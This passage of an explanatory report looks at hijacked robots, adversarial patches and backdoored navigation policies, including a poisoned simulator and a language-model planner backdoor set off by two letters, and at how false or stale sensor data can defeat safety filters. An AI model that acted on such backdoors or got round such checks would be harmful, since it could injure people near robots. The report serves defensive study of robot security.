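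Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, the security researchers who found the service, tested it only on each other's robots. They left open whether anyone had abused it, and Makris told Axios they could not say whether Unitree had intended surveillance or been careless. Unitree said hackers had illegally obtained a management key and used it to change data and programs on users' machines. Taken literally, this describes abuse, but Axios reports no victim, and the company may have meant the researchers' tests. Unitree shut the service down and said its newer models were more secure and unaffected.

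On 20 September 2025, Makris and Finisterre disclosed a different flaw in those newer models. It let someone within Bluetooth range take complete control of Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that an infected robot could also search for other Unitree robots nearby and infect them. The published demonstration only restarted a robot, and IEEE Spectrum describes no malicious use.

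Makris and Finisterre had first contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, it announced that it had finished most of the fixes and would release them soon. In the meantime, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of the security company Alias Robotics advised owners to switch off Bluetooth and connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. Makris was particularly concerned about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who had begun testing a Go2.

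*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a demonstration that December in which a researcher from the security firm Darknavy took full control of a Unitree humanoid robot in front of a reporter. After about a minute, the robot stopped responding to its controller, then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist.

### Vacuums, mowers and robot dogs, 2026

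In February 2026, the engineer Sammy Azdoufal was building an app to steer DJI's Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. He found by accident that he could control about 6,700 of these vacuums around the world and view their floor plans and live video, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*. He reported the problem to DJI, which released updates, but some other security concerns remained at the time.

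In May, Makris, who was in Germany, took control of a Yarbo robot lawnmower nearly 6,000 miles away. The mower weighed about 90 kilograms, and Sean Hollister, a reporter for The Verge who had agreed to the test, lay in its path. Futurism's *Hacker Takes Over Robot Lawnmower, Runs Over Innocent Man* reports that the mower climbed onto Hollister's chest before Makris backed it off, and that Hollister was unharmed. All Yarbo robots shared one administrator password, and Makris produced a map of more than 11,000 of them. He said the emergency stop button offered little protection because a hacker could send another command to turn the robot back on.

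INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the opening as a hidden backdoor that survives a factory reset. Yarbo had told customers that their robots were completely secure, but its co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann then called the core findings accurate and apologised (Yarbo, 2026). The company temporarily disabled the remote diagnostic connections and reset the passwords. It later gave each robot its own credentials and let users command only robots they own or have permission to use.

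The Vision 60 is a rugged robot dog from Ghost Robotics. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) warned on 27 July that anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it and change its satellite positioning and LiDAR settings without logging in. Another flaw allowed an attacker to lock out the legitimate operator. The advisory lists no solution and marks none of the flaws as exploited. It was the second warning in nine months, after INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) covered one critical and two high-severity flaws in the same robot.

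In August, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two ways to take over the computer that controls the movement of Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid, one of which starts within Bluetooth range. Unitree had added a missing ownership check to its cloud service in July, but as of 28 August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm which firmware version fixed the robot itself. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that new firmware released on 1 September blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked it. The same article describes a flaw in Shark's robot vacuums that let a researcher use one vacuum's credentials to control another that he owned. SharkNinja fixed the flaw on its servers in July, and there is no public evidence that criminals used it.

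A general search of news reports on hijacked robots up to December 2026 finds software flaws and demonstrations in laboratories or on stage, but no confirmed real-world attack on a learned navigation policy. Such a search could easily miss one. If a printed patch misled a delivery robot, the operator would probably think the robot had made a mistake and have little reason to report an attack.

### Is the software or the policy easier to attack?

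An attacker with the access that Pudu's service allowed could change a robot's destination without using an adversarial example. Someone with full control of a robot's computer can also drive the motors directly, as Darknavy did with the humanoid. Robust training would not help in either case, because the policy either receives correct observations or does not run.

The software attacks also needed less preparation. Gleave and colleagues trained each hostile opponent for 20 million steps, and Pan and colleagues' printed patch produced the intended action in at most 55% of single views. Azdoufal gained control of thousands of vacuums without trying to attack them. Xu Zikai, a researcher Qiao interviewed, compares a robot's security to a barrel that holds water only up to its shortest stave, because attackers break in at the weakest point.

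Flaws of this kind are common. In December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of publicly disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 167 of the database's 255 robot records (65.5%) describe flaws that someone could attack over a network without logging in or needing any action by the user. Only 127 of the 255 (49.8%) had confirmed evidence of a fix. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety.

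These figures count known flaws rather than attacks. They also cannot show that policies are more secure than the software around them, because a software flaw usually gets an official number and public record, while a neural network's weakness to a printed patch usually appears only in a research paper.

The policy is a concern because an attacker can exploit it without logging in to the robot. A printed patch laid on the floor can make the policy issue a harmful command while the robot's software stays intact. A poisoned simulator can put a backdoor in the policy before the robot enters service. The manufacturer then distributes the backdoored policy through its normal update system, where a digital signature would confirm only that the file came from the manufacturer.

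At the CYBERSEC 2026 security conference in Taiwan, a researcher used a flyer to make a robot dog raise its fists, according to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*. VicOne, a security company that also helped build the database, had trained the dog to make a heart gesture when it saw a picture of a smiling woman and to take up a fighting stance when it saw a boxer. The researcher held the flyer, which had large, bold words about combat, in front of the woman's picture. The demonstration shows how little access an attack can require, but it is not evidence about navigation, because the dog's model chose gestures rather than routes and VicOne sells robot security. A poisoned model can respond to an even smaller signal. 24tv.ua's *Інженери змогли обманути робота так, щоб той відрізав пальці користувача* describes a laboratory backdoor in a robot's language-model planner that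 is activated by two letters at the end of a request.

Policies are also harder to repair. Pudu delivered a fix within days of first replying to the researcher, and Shark's owners did not have to install anything. A company that discovers an adversarial patch that can steer its policy would have to find or retrain the policy's weak spot, test the robot again and hope that no other patch works. Gleave and colleagues retrained their simulated runners against one hostile opponent, but new opponents still beat them.

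On present evidence, the software around the navigation policy is weaker than the policy itself. Flaws in that software let outsiders control thousands of machines remotely, whereas attacks on learned navigation have worked only in simulation and on researchers' own robots. The policy could become the weaker point as manufacturers fix the easier flaws, because ownership checks and separate passwords do not make it less vulnerable.

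An attacker can also combine the two kinds of attack. Many attacks on policies require a map, recordings or the network's parameters, and someone who breaks into the robot may be able to copy all of them. The copies remain useful after the manufacturer fixes the flaw, at least until it changes the policy. The SleeperNets attacker must break into the training computer before planting the backdoor, so ordinary computer security would also prevent that attack.

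### Six ways a wrong route does harm

The consequences depend on where the robot goes and what it carries, and much less on how the attacker changed the route.

| Harm | Example |
|---|---|
| Collision | A warehouse vehicle takes a route past a blind corner just as a worker steps out |
| Entry to a forbidden area | A cleaning robot drives from a hospital corridor into an operating room |
| Late or wrong delivery | A robot brings medicine to the wrong ward, or an hour after the patient needed it |
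| Blocked exit | A hospital cart stops in front of a fire door during an evacuation |
| Drained battery | Repeated detours leave warehouse robots without power in the middle of a shift |
| One fault across a fleet | Every robot in a warehouse turns the wrong way at the same floor marking |

A robot can enter a forbidden area, such as an operating room, without touching anything. Its LiDAR would not reveal the mistake, because the room's floor is as clear as the corridor outside. Software can mark the room as blocked in the cost map, but an attacker who can edit the map can remove the mark. The mark also has no effect on a policy that steers only by camera and LiDAR.

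Small delays add up when they affect every trip. In Szvoren and colleagues' simulated warehouse, one false obstacle made trips 36% longer on average. If every trip in a real warehouse took that much longer, 20 robots would deliver only about as much as 15 did before. A robot that could complete 100 trips on one charge would complete about 73, assuming it used the same power per minute. Neither loss would necessarily look like an attack, since heavy traffic or an ageing battery could have the same effect.

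Stopping is usually the safe response to a problem, but a robot that stops in a corridor can block an exit. A cart 70 centimetres wide in a corridor 1.5 metres wide leaves a gap of at most 80 centimetres, which is enough for people on foot but too narrow for a hospital bed about a metre wide.

A group of robots can normally cover for a broken one, but not if a shared fault disables them all. Suppose a hospital has ten robots, each out of service 1% of the time for unrelated reasons. The chance that five or more are out of service at once is about 1 in 40 million. If all ten run the same backdoored policy and the hospital puts up a poster that happens to resemble the trigger, all ten could fail on the same morning. As with Yarbo's shared password, an attack that works on one robot is likely to work on the rest. Yarbo could give each robot its own password, but training a separate policy for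 each robot would multiply the cost of training and testing.

### Stopping distance and energy

When a robot detects a person in its path, it keeps moving at full speed until it reacts, and then travels farther while it brakes:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the reaction time and a is the braking rate. A vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, travels 0.45 metres before it brakes and 1.125 metres while braking, so it needs about 1.6 metres to stop.

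A classical local planner can only partly make up for a bad route, because the vehicle needs distance to stop. Suppose a false map sends the vehicle close past a blind corner, and a person steps out 1 metre ahead. Even if the LiDAR detects the person at once and the brakes work perfectly, the vehicle is still moving at just over 1 metre per second when it reaches them. To stop in time, it would have to approach the corner no faster than about 1.1 metres per second.

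Braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 13 miles per hour, the top speed of Coco 2, a robot with the same reaction time and braking rate would need almost 19 metres to stop, so a robot that fast needs much stronger brakes or has to slow down near people.

The energy of a collision also grows with the square of speed:

kinetic energy = ½ × mass × v²

A 300-kilogram vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second has about 340 joules of kinetic energy. A 1-kilogram robot moving at 0.22 metres per second, about the weight and top speed of the smallest TurtleBot 3, has about 0.024 joules, so the vehicle has roughly 14,000 times as much energy.

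If the vehicle pinned a person against a wall, and its bumper and the person's body compressed by a total of 5 centimetres, the average force would be about 6,800 newtons, roughly the weight of 700 kilograms. Under the same assumptions, the small robot would exert about half a newton, the weight of 50 grams. A person free to move would absorb less of the vehicle's energy but could be injured further by falling.

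A laboratory collision shows that an attack can make a policy choose a dangerous action, but it is almost no evidence of the injury that the same action would cause on a larger machine. The attack may also cause crashes more or less often on the larger machine. An error that lasts half a second carries a TurtleBot 11 centimetres and a 300-kilogram vehicle 75 centimetres, so the vehicle has less chance to recover before it hits something. But the vehicle is also more likely to have a separate braking system that ignores the policy. An attack success rate measured on a TurtleBot doesn't show which effect is stronger.

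Robots also injure people without any attacker. Xu told Qiao that an out-of-control robot had injured the foot of someone at his company, and that a four-legged robot had run into children at a robot conference in Beijing in August 2025. Kinetic energy is an incomplete measure of danger, because a slow machine can still crush or cut. Yarbo's mower did not need to move fast to pin Hollister to the ground, and its blades could have reached him if Makris had not stopped it.

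## Safety checks outside the learned policy, and the rules that apply

Robust training aims to improve the policy's decisions. Engineers can also limit what the robot does when the policy gives a wrong command. This requires a safety check that works independently of the policy, such as a scanner that triggers the brakes or a program that checks the proposed route. The check works the same way whether the wrong command came from a printed patch, a backdoor or an ordinary mistake, so engineers don't have to foresee the exact attack.

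### A scanner wired to the brakes

Many warehouse vehicles carry a safety-rated laser scanner, a LiDAR used only to monitor a fixed area in front of the vehicle called the protective field. If anything enters the field, the scanner triggers the brakes through its own wiring. Neither a policy that keeps commanding full speed nor an intruder who controls only the navigation computer can override it.

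The scanner's field must be at least as long as the vehicle's stopping distance. A vehicle that takes 1.6 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second needs a field of 1.6 metres plus a margin. In a narrow aisle, a field that long would stop the vehicle at every turn, so vehicles often switch to a shorter field at low speed. An attacker who could select the short field at full speed would make the scanner react too late.

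These scanners usually cover one flat plane near the floor, so they can miss a descending staircase or a load that sticks out higher up. ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires performance level d for detecting people, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. That safety rating covers failing parts but not attacks such as aiming a laser at the sensor, which Nagata and colleagues did with an ordinary LiDAR.

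### How fast a robot may approach a wall

A scanner can only stop the vehicle, whereas a safety filter can also slow it down or turn it. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. In its simplest form, the barrier condition is

rate of change of h ≥ −h

which means that h may shrink by at most its own value per second. Let h be the distance to a wall beyond a margin of 0.5 metres. At 1.5 metres from the wall, h is 1 metre. Driving straight at the wall shrinks h by the robot's speed, so the robot may approach at no more than 1 metre per second. At 1 metre from the wall the limit is 0.5 metres per second, and at 0.6 metres it is 0.1. The limit reaches zero at the margin, so the robot never crosses it.

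The filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition. At 1.5 metres from the wall, it reduces a command of 1.5 metres per second to 1 and leaves a command of 0.6 unchanged. These reductions slow the robot's approach. At the highest permitted speed, the robot takes 3 seconds to cover 95 of the 100 centimetres between it and the margin, compared with about 1 second without the filter.

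The simple condition also assumes that the robot can change speed at once. A robot that follows the limit exactly has to brake at 1.5 metres per second squared when moving at 1.5 metres per second, but the warehouse vehicle from the earlier braking example can brake at only 1. An engineer can solve this by letting h shrink by only two-thirds of its value per second. The vehicle then starts to slow 2.75 metres from the wall instead of 2, which is safer but slower.

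*SAFTER* (2026) describes a more complete filter for a robot that navigates by LiDAR. The filter converts every LiDAR return into a point on the edge of an obstacle and calculates how the robot would move among these points, including the delay before its actual speed reaches the commanded speed. It treats the points as stationary during each computation, which is accurate for walls. But a person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 15 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so the filter depends on receiving fresh scans quickly.

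### The same false distance in the policy and the filter

Suppose an attacker makes the wall appear 2 metres farther away than it is. When the robot is 1.5 metres from the wall, the filter receives a distance of 3.5 metres and allows up to 3 metres per second. The policy, which uses the same sensor, commands 1.5 metres per second, so the filter passes the command unchanged and the robot hits the wall one second later. Even at impact, the filter receives a distance of 2 metres and still allows 1.5 metres per second.

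Small errors do much less harm. If the readings are 5 centimetres too long, the robot halts 45 centimetres from the wall instead of 50. Tiny coordinated changes can greatly alter a neural network's output, but they barely affect a filter that uses each distance directly. The attacker therefore needs a large false reading, which is easier to detect.

False distance readings that are too short stop the robot. If the reading is 1 metre too short, the robot halts 1.5 metres from the wall, and a phantom obstacle half a metre ahead prevents it from moving forward.

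A filter that works from camera images loses some of this resistance to small errors. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) trains such a filter to imitate another filter that has information the robot's camera does not provide. In simulated reconstructions of an outdoor area, a lobby and a library, the filter checked the commands of several navigation policies, including one trained by reinforcement learning, while a person walked through the scene. Each combination of policy, filter and scene was tested in 100 trials. This approach could bring filters to robots without LiDAR. But if the policy and the filter share a camera, a printed patch appears in the input to both, and an attacker could search for a pattern that misleads both networks.

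A simple check outside the policy can enforce a limit even when the policy receives false readings. The ROSMASTER R2 that Fan and colleagues attacked had learned its speed limit in training, and it exceeded that limit on 4.2% of steps even with correct readings. Nothing outside the policy enforced the limit when the readings were false. A limiter that read the wheel speed directly could have held the robot to 0.36 metres per second whatever the camera data contained, although the robot could still have left the track at or below that speed.

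### Attacks on the filters themselves

*Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) corrupted the distances given to a simulated humanoid's filters just before each filter computed its limits. One test added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.10, and another supplied data up to 10 simulation steps old. Old data can be as harmful as false data. If a robot approaches a wall at 1 metre per second, a reading half a second old makes the wall appear half a metre too far away, which uses up the whole margin in the wall example. Neither disturbance was designed to do the most harm, so these tests measure reliability more than security.

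*Not an Accident* (2026) comes closest to a deliberate attack on a ground robot's safety filter. It shows that attackers can exploit weaknesses in existing filter algorithms for humanoid robots to cause collisions. The filter that Wu, Yang and colleagues built into their four-legged robots' training faced a different kind of opponent, who could get in the way but not falsify readings. Nobody appears to have published a test of a safety filter on a wheeled delivery or warehouse robot under deliberate attack.

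One response is to build the uncertainty into the filter. *GUARDIAN* (2026) presents a filter based on reachability, the calculation of every state that a system could get into. The filter allows for uncertainty in the robot's state, so an attack on the perception software does not automatically defeat it. In the wall example, a filter that allowed for errors of 2 metres would treat a reading of 3.5 metres as 1.5 and limit the robot to 1 metre per second, which would defeat the attack. But with correct readings, the same filter would keep the robot at least 2.5 metres from any wall, so the robot could not drive down an ordinary corridor.

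### Correcting the input or overriding the command

The most detailed of these tests, *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026), compared two ways to protect a learned drone policy from false satellite positions. The policy, trained with PPO on accurate positions, set each drone to slow down, hold its speed or speed up once a second, to keep the drones at least 100 metres apart. In each simulated episode, about 65 drones flew crossing and merging routes at a cruising speed of 20 metres per second. To hide danger, an adversary shifted the reported positions by up to 60 metres and the reported speeds by up to 2 metres per second.

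Both filters start by working out the most dangerous situation that the reported data could conceal, with drones closer together and approaching faster than they appear. They differ in the next step:

- The action filter tests the policy's command against a barrier condition and replaces the command if it fails. The barrier combines separation with closing speed and may shrink by at most 20% per second.
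- The observation filter gives the policy the dangerous situation as its input and does not touch the command.

The table shows the results for an observation filter that allowed for position errors of 42 metres. A near miss means that two drones came within 100 metres of each other.

| Largest position error | Near misses per episode, no filter | Near misses per episode, observation filter |
|---|---|---|
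| None | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 15 m | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 21 m | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 30 m | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 45 m | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 60 m | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Averaged over all the error levels tested, near misses fell from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode with the filter. When positions were accurate, they rose from 0.02 to 0.08. Each rate comes from 100 episodes, so that is about eight near misses instead of two, and chance could explain the difference. A filter that assumed the full 60 metres of error also raised the rate when positions were accurate, while one that assumed only 6 metres gave little protection against errors of 15 metres or more.

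The action filter made no measurable difference. At its most pessimistic setting, it overrode almost every command when the real errors were small, but near misses still did not fall. Zongo and Wei argue that the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over many seconds, and that the filter breaks up these sequences by overriding single commands, because its barrier condition considers only the next second. This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Giving closing speed more weight should make the filter intervene earlier, yet it made the results worse, and at the highest weight the drones did worse than with no filter.

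The comparison does not show that barrier filters fail in general, because Zongo and Wei designed this one by hand and added it after training, and it could choose among only three speed changes. They point out that an action filter can offer a formal guarantee that doesn't depend on the policy, which a certification authority may demand. The observation filter's effectiveness depends on how well the policy responds to the corrected input.

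Zongo and Wei expect the observation filter to slow drones down more often, but they did not measure the delay. A drone that flew one kilometre of a 10-kilometre route at 7.5 metres per second, the lowest speed in the study, would arrive 83 seconds late on a trip that normally takes just over eight minutes. The filters' computing time was negligible.

The choice of attack also favoured the defence, because the filter always assumed more danger than it observed and the adversary only hid danger. An attacker who wanted to cause delays could make drones appear closer together than they were, and the filter would then exaggerate the danger further. The study also assumed that the drones' headings were correct. Zongo and Wei acknowledge that false headings could defeat the filter by making a head-on approach look like a crossing.

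### A classical planner that checks the route

A collision check has no reason to stop a robot that drives safely into the wrong room. Preventing that requires a check on the route, and a classical planner can provide one. When a learned planner proposes a route, the checking program can reject it for any of these reasons:

- The route does not end at the ordered destination.
- It crosses a blocked cell or a forbidden area.
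- It is much longer than the route that A* finds on a trusted map.

The robot could then follow the A* route or ask an operator. The first test alone would have caught every map where the obstacle added by Wang and colleagues kept the new route from reaching the goal. Comparing the route with A*'s would add little delay, since A* searches even a large map in a fraction of a second.

A policy that outputs only velocities gives the checking program no complete route to check. The program can instead repeatedly calculate the length of the A* route from the robot's current position to the goal. If this route is 60 metres long at the start and the robot moves at 1 metre per second, about 30 metres should remain after 30 seconds. If 55 metres remain, the program could alert an operator without identifying the cause, which could be a crowd, a closed corridor or a second robot herding the first towards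 a trap.

If A* is reliable enough to check the route, the robot could simply follow A*, so the check removes most of the reason to use a learned planner on a fixed grid. This objection is weaker for a policy that steers through crowds, because A* then only has to supply the general course while the policy steers around people.

The checking program needs its own map, its own position source and a destination that the attacker cannot change. The false obstacle that Szvoren and colleagues added to a cost map would also lengthen the A* route, so a program using the same cost map would approve the detour. In Pudu's case, every route check would have passed, because the attacker could change the order itself. No published experiment appears to have tested such route checks against an attacker.

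### Sensors that contradict each other

A robot can also detect false readings by comparing sensors. If LiDAR-based localisation reports a movement of 3 metres in one second while the wheels have turned far enough for only 1 metre, at least one of the two measurements is wrong. But wheels slip, so the robot has to tolerate some disagreement, perhaps 2 centimetres per second at walking pace. An attack that shifts the estimated position by 1 centimetre per second would stay within that tolerance and still produce an error of 3 metres after five minutes. The robot therefore also needs to occasionally check its position against something the attacker is not falsifying, such as a marker at a known doorway.

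A robot with two sensors can detect that their readings conflict, but not which sensor is wrong. A third sensor can make it possible to identify the wrong one if the attacker has compromised only one of the three. With only two sensors, a filter can allow only commands that are safe according to both readings. In a test reported in *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), a drone stayed out of unsafe regions while one of its two sensor units was under attack.

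Comparing sensor readings works only if the sensors are independent. Two cameras that use the same image-processing software can fail together, and *Not an Accident* cites earlier work on attacks that are invisible to both the camera and the LiDAR of a driverless car. Comparison also doesn't help against a printed patch or a hostile pedestrian, because every reading is accurate.

A sudden rise in the safety filter's corrections can be another warning sign. If the filter normally corrects the policy on 1% of steps and suddenly corrects it on 20%, either the place is unfamiliar or someone is interfering. This only works if corrections are normally rare, and they were not rare with Zongo and Wei's action filter at its most pessimistic setting.

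### Which check catches which harm

| Harm | Scanner or barrier filter | Route and destination checks | Sensor comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Yes, if the real obstacle appears in time | Partly, by avoiding blind corners | Only if false readings are the cause |
| Entry to a forbidden area | No | Yes, if the map and position are correct | Only if a false position is the cause |
| Late or wrong delivery | No, and may add delay | Yes, if the order is genuine | Only if false readings are the cause |
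| Blocked exit | No, and may cause it | Partly, by choosing where the robot waits | No |
| Drained battery | No | Yes, if the program adds up detours over many trips | Rarely |
| One fault across a fleet | Only the resulting collisions | Yes, if one program monitors the whole fleet | No, if the readings are true |

The table shows how much of the harm lies outside the reach of collision protection, which is the most mature of these techniques.

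The checks can also conflict, as when a scanner stops a cart in front of a fire door that must be kept clear. Engineers can reduce this problem by defining places where the robot may not stop and letting it move slowly to the nearest permitted spot. That exception needs care, because an attacker who can trigger it can move a robot that should stand still.

### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, contains the most specific rules on tampering with robots. Its annex on safety requirements obliges manufacturers to do the following:

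- Protect software and data that are critical for compliance with the safety requirements against accidental and intentional corruption.
- Make the machine record interventions in its software, whether legitimate or not, and identify the software that it needs to operate safely.
- Build control systems that withstand, where appropriate, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation.
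- Keep a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software for five years after each upload.

Autonomous mobile machines must either work in an enclosed, protected zone or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, and the risk assessment may require both. Where a remote supervisor is relevant, the supervisory function may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, which limits what an intruder could do through the supervisor's controls. The machine must not operate while that function is inactive, so an intruder may be able to stop it by cutting the connection.

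The regulation comes closest to requiring a route check in its rule for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Their control systems must not let them act beyond their "defined task and movement space". A cleaning robot that entered an operating room would break this rule. The regulation's definitions do not explain "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a policy that keeps learning in use, but it may not cover one that stays fixed after training.

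How strictly the law treats learned safety functions also depends on this term. Safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning are on a short list of products that need a specific conformity assessment before sale. A manufacturer whose policy only chooses the route, while a conventional scanner protects people, can argue that the policy performs no safety function. The law therefore encourages the design engineers would choose anyway, but it subjects the route to less scrutiny.

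The regulation excludes aircraft, machinery specially designed for military or police purposes and, in most cases, household appliances, so it probably does not cover home robot vacuums.

### Poisoned training and adversarial inputs

The rules on corruption and malicious attempts do not mention poisoned training data or adversarial examples. A printed patch that makes a robot collide with a person would arguably count as a foreseeable malicious attempt, because researchers have published such attacks. The rules fit a poisoned simulator less well, because the backdoor is already in the policy when the manufacturer installs it, and a record of later interventions would not reveal it.

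A more explicit rule for machinery is coming. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, lists data poisoning and adversarial examples among the threats that high-risk systems must address where appropriate. In July 2026, the EU amended the act and empowered the Commission to add the act's relevant requirements to the Machinery Regulation. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendment, the Commission must transfer the whole section on high-risk requirements, including Article 15. Until then, most of the act's high-risk rules do not apply directly to machinery.

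EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the change as covering AI systems that perform a safety function in a machine. The amended AI Act defines a safety component more broadly, including any component whose failure endangers people or property. Whether a navigation policy backed by a separate scanner meets that definition will probably depend on how much danger remains if the policy fails but the scanner still works.

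The Cyber Resilience Act covers connected products in general, including many that the Machinery Regulation leaves out. It requires protection against unauthorised access and a process for fixing vulnerabilities. These requirements address flaws like those in Pudu's and Yarbo's systems more directly than they address attacks on a learned policy. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, added requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety.

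### Application dates and requested delays

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), manufacturers asked the Commission to postpone two of the regulation's cybersecurity provisions, on protection against corruption and the five-year log, until 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements apply. They argued that the provisions were unclear and that the relevant standards would not appear until late 2026. They did not ask to postpone the duty to withstand malicious attempts. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, reports that industry also wanted at least 24 more months for the rules on AI.

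No such postponement appears to have happened. A Northern Ireland Assembly document written after the July amendment still gives 20 January 2027. On 5 October 2026, Cyprus News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026) also reported a January start, but gave the date as the 14th. The AI Act was delayed, however, and the Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products.

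Dealers may keep selling robots that manufacturers placed on the EU market under the previous directive before 20 January 2027, so robots without these protections will remain in use for years.
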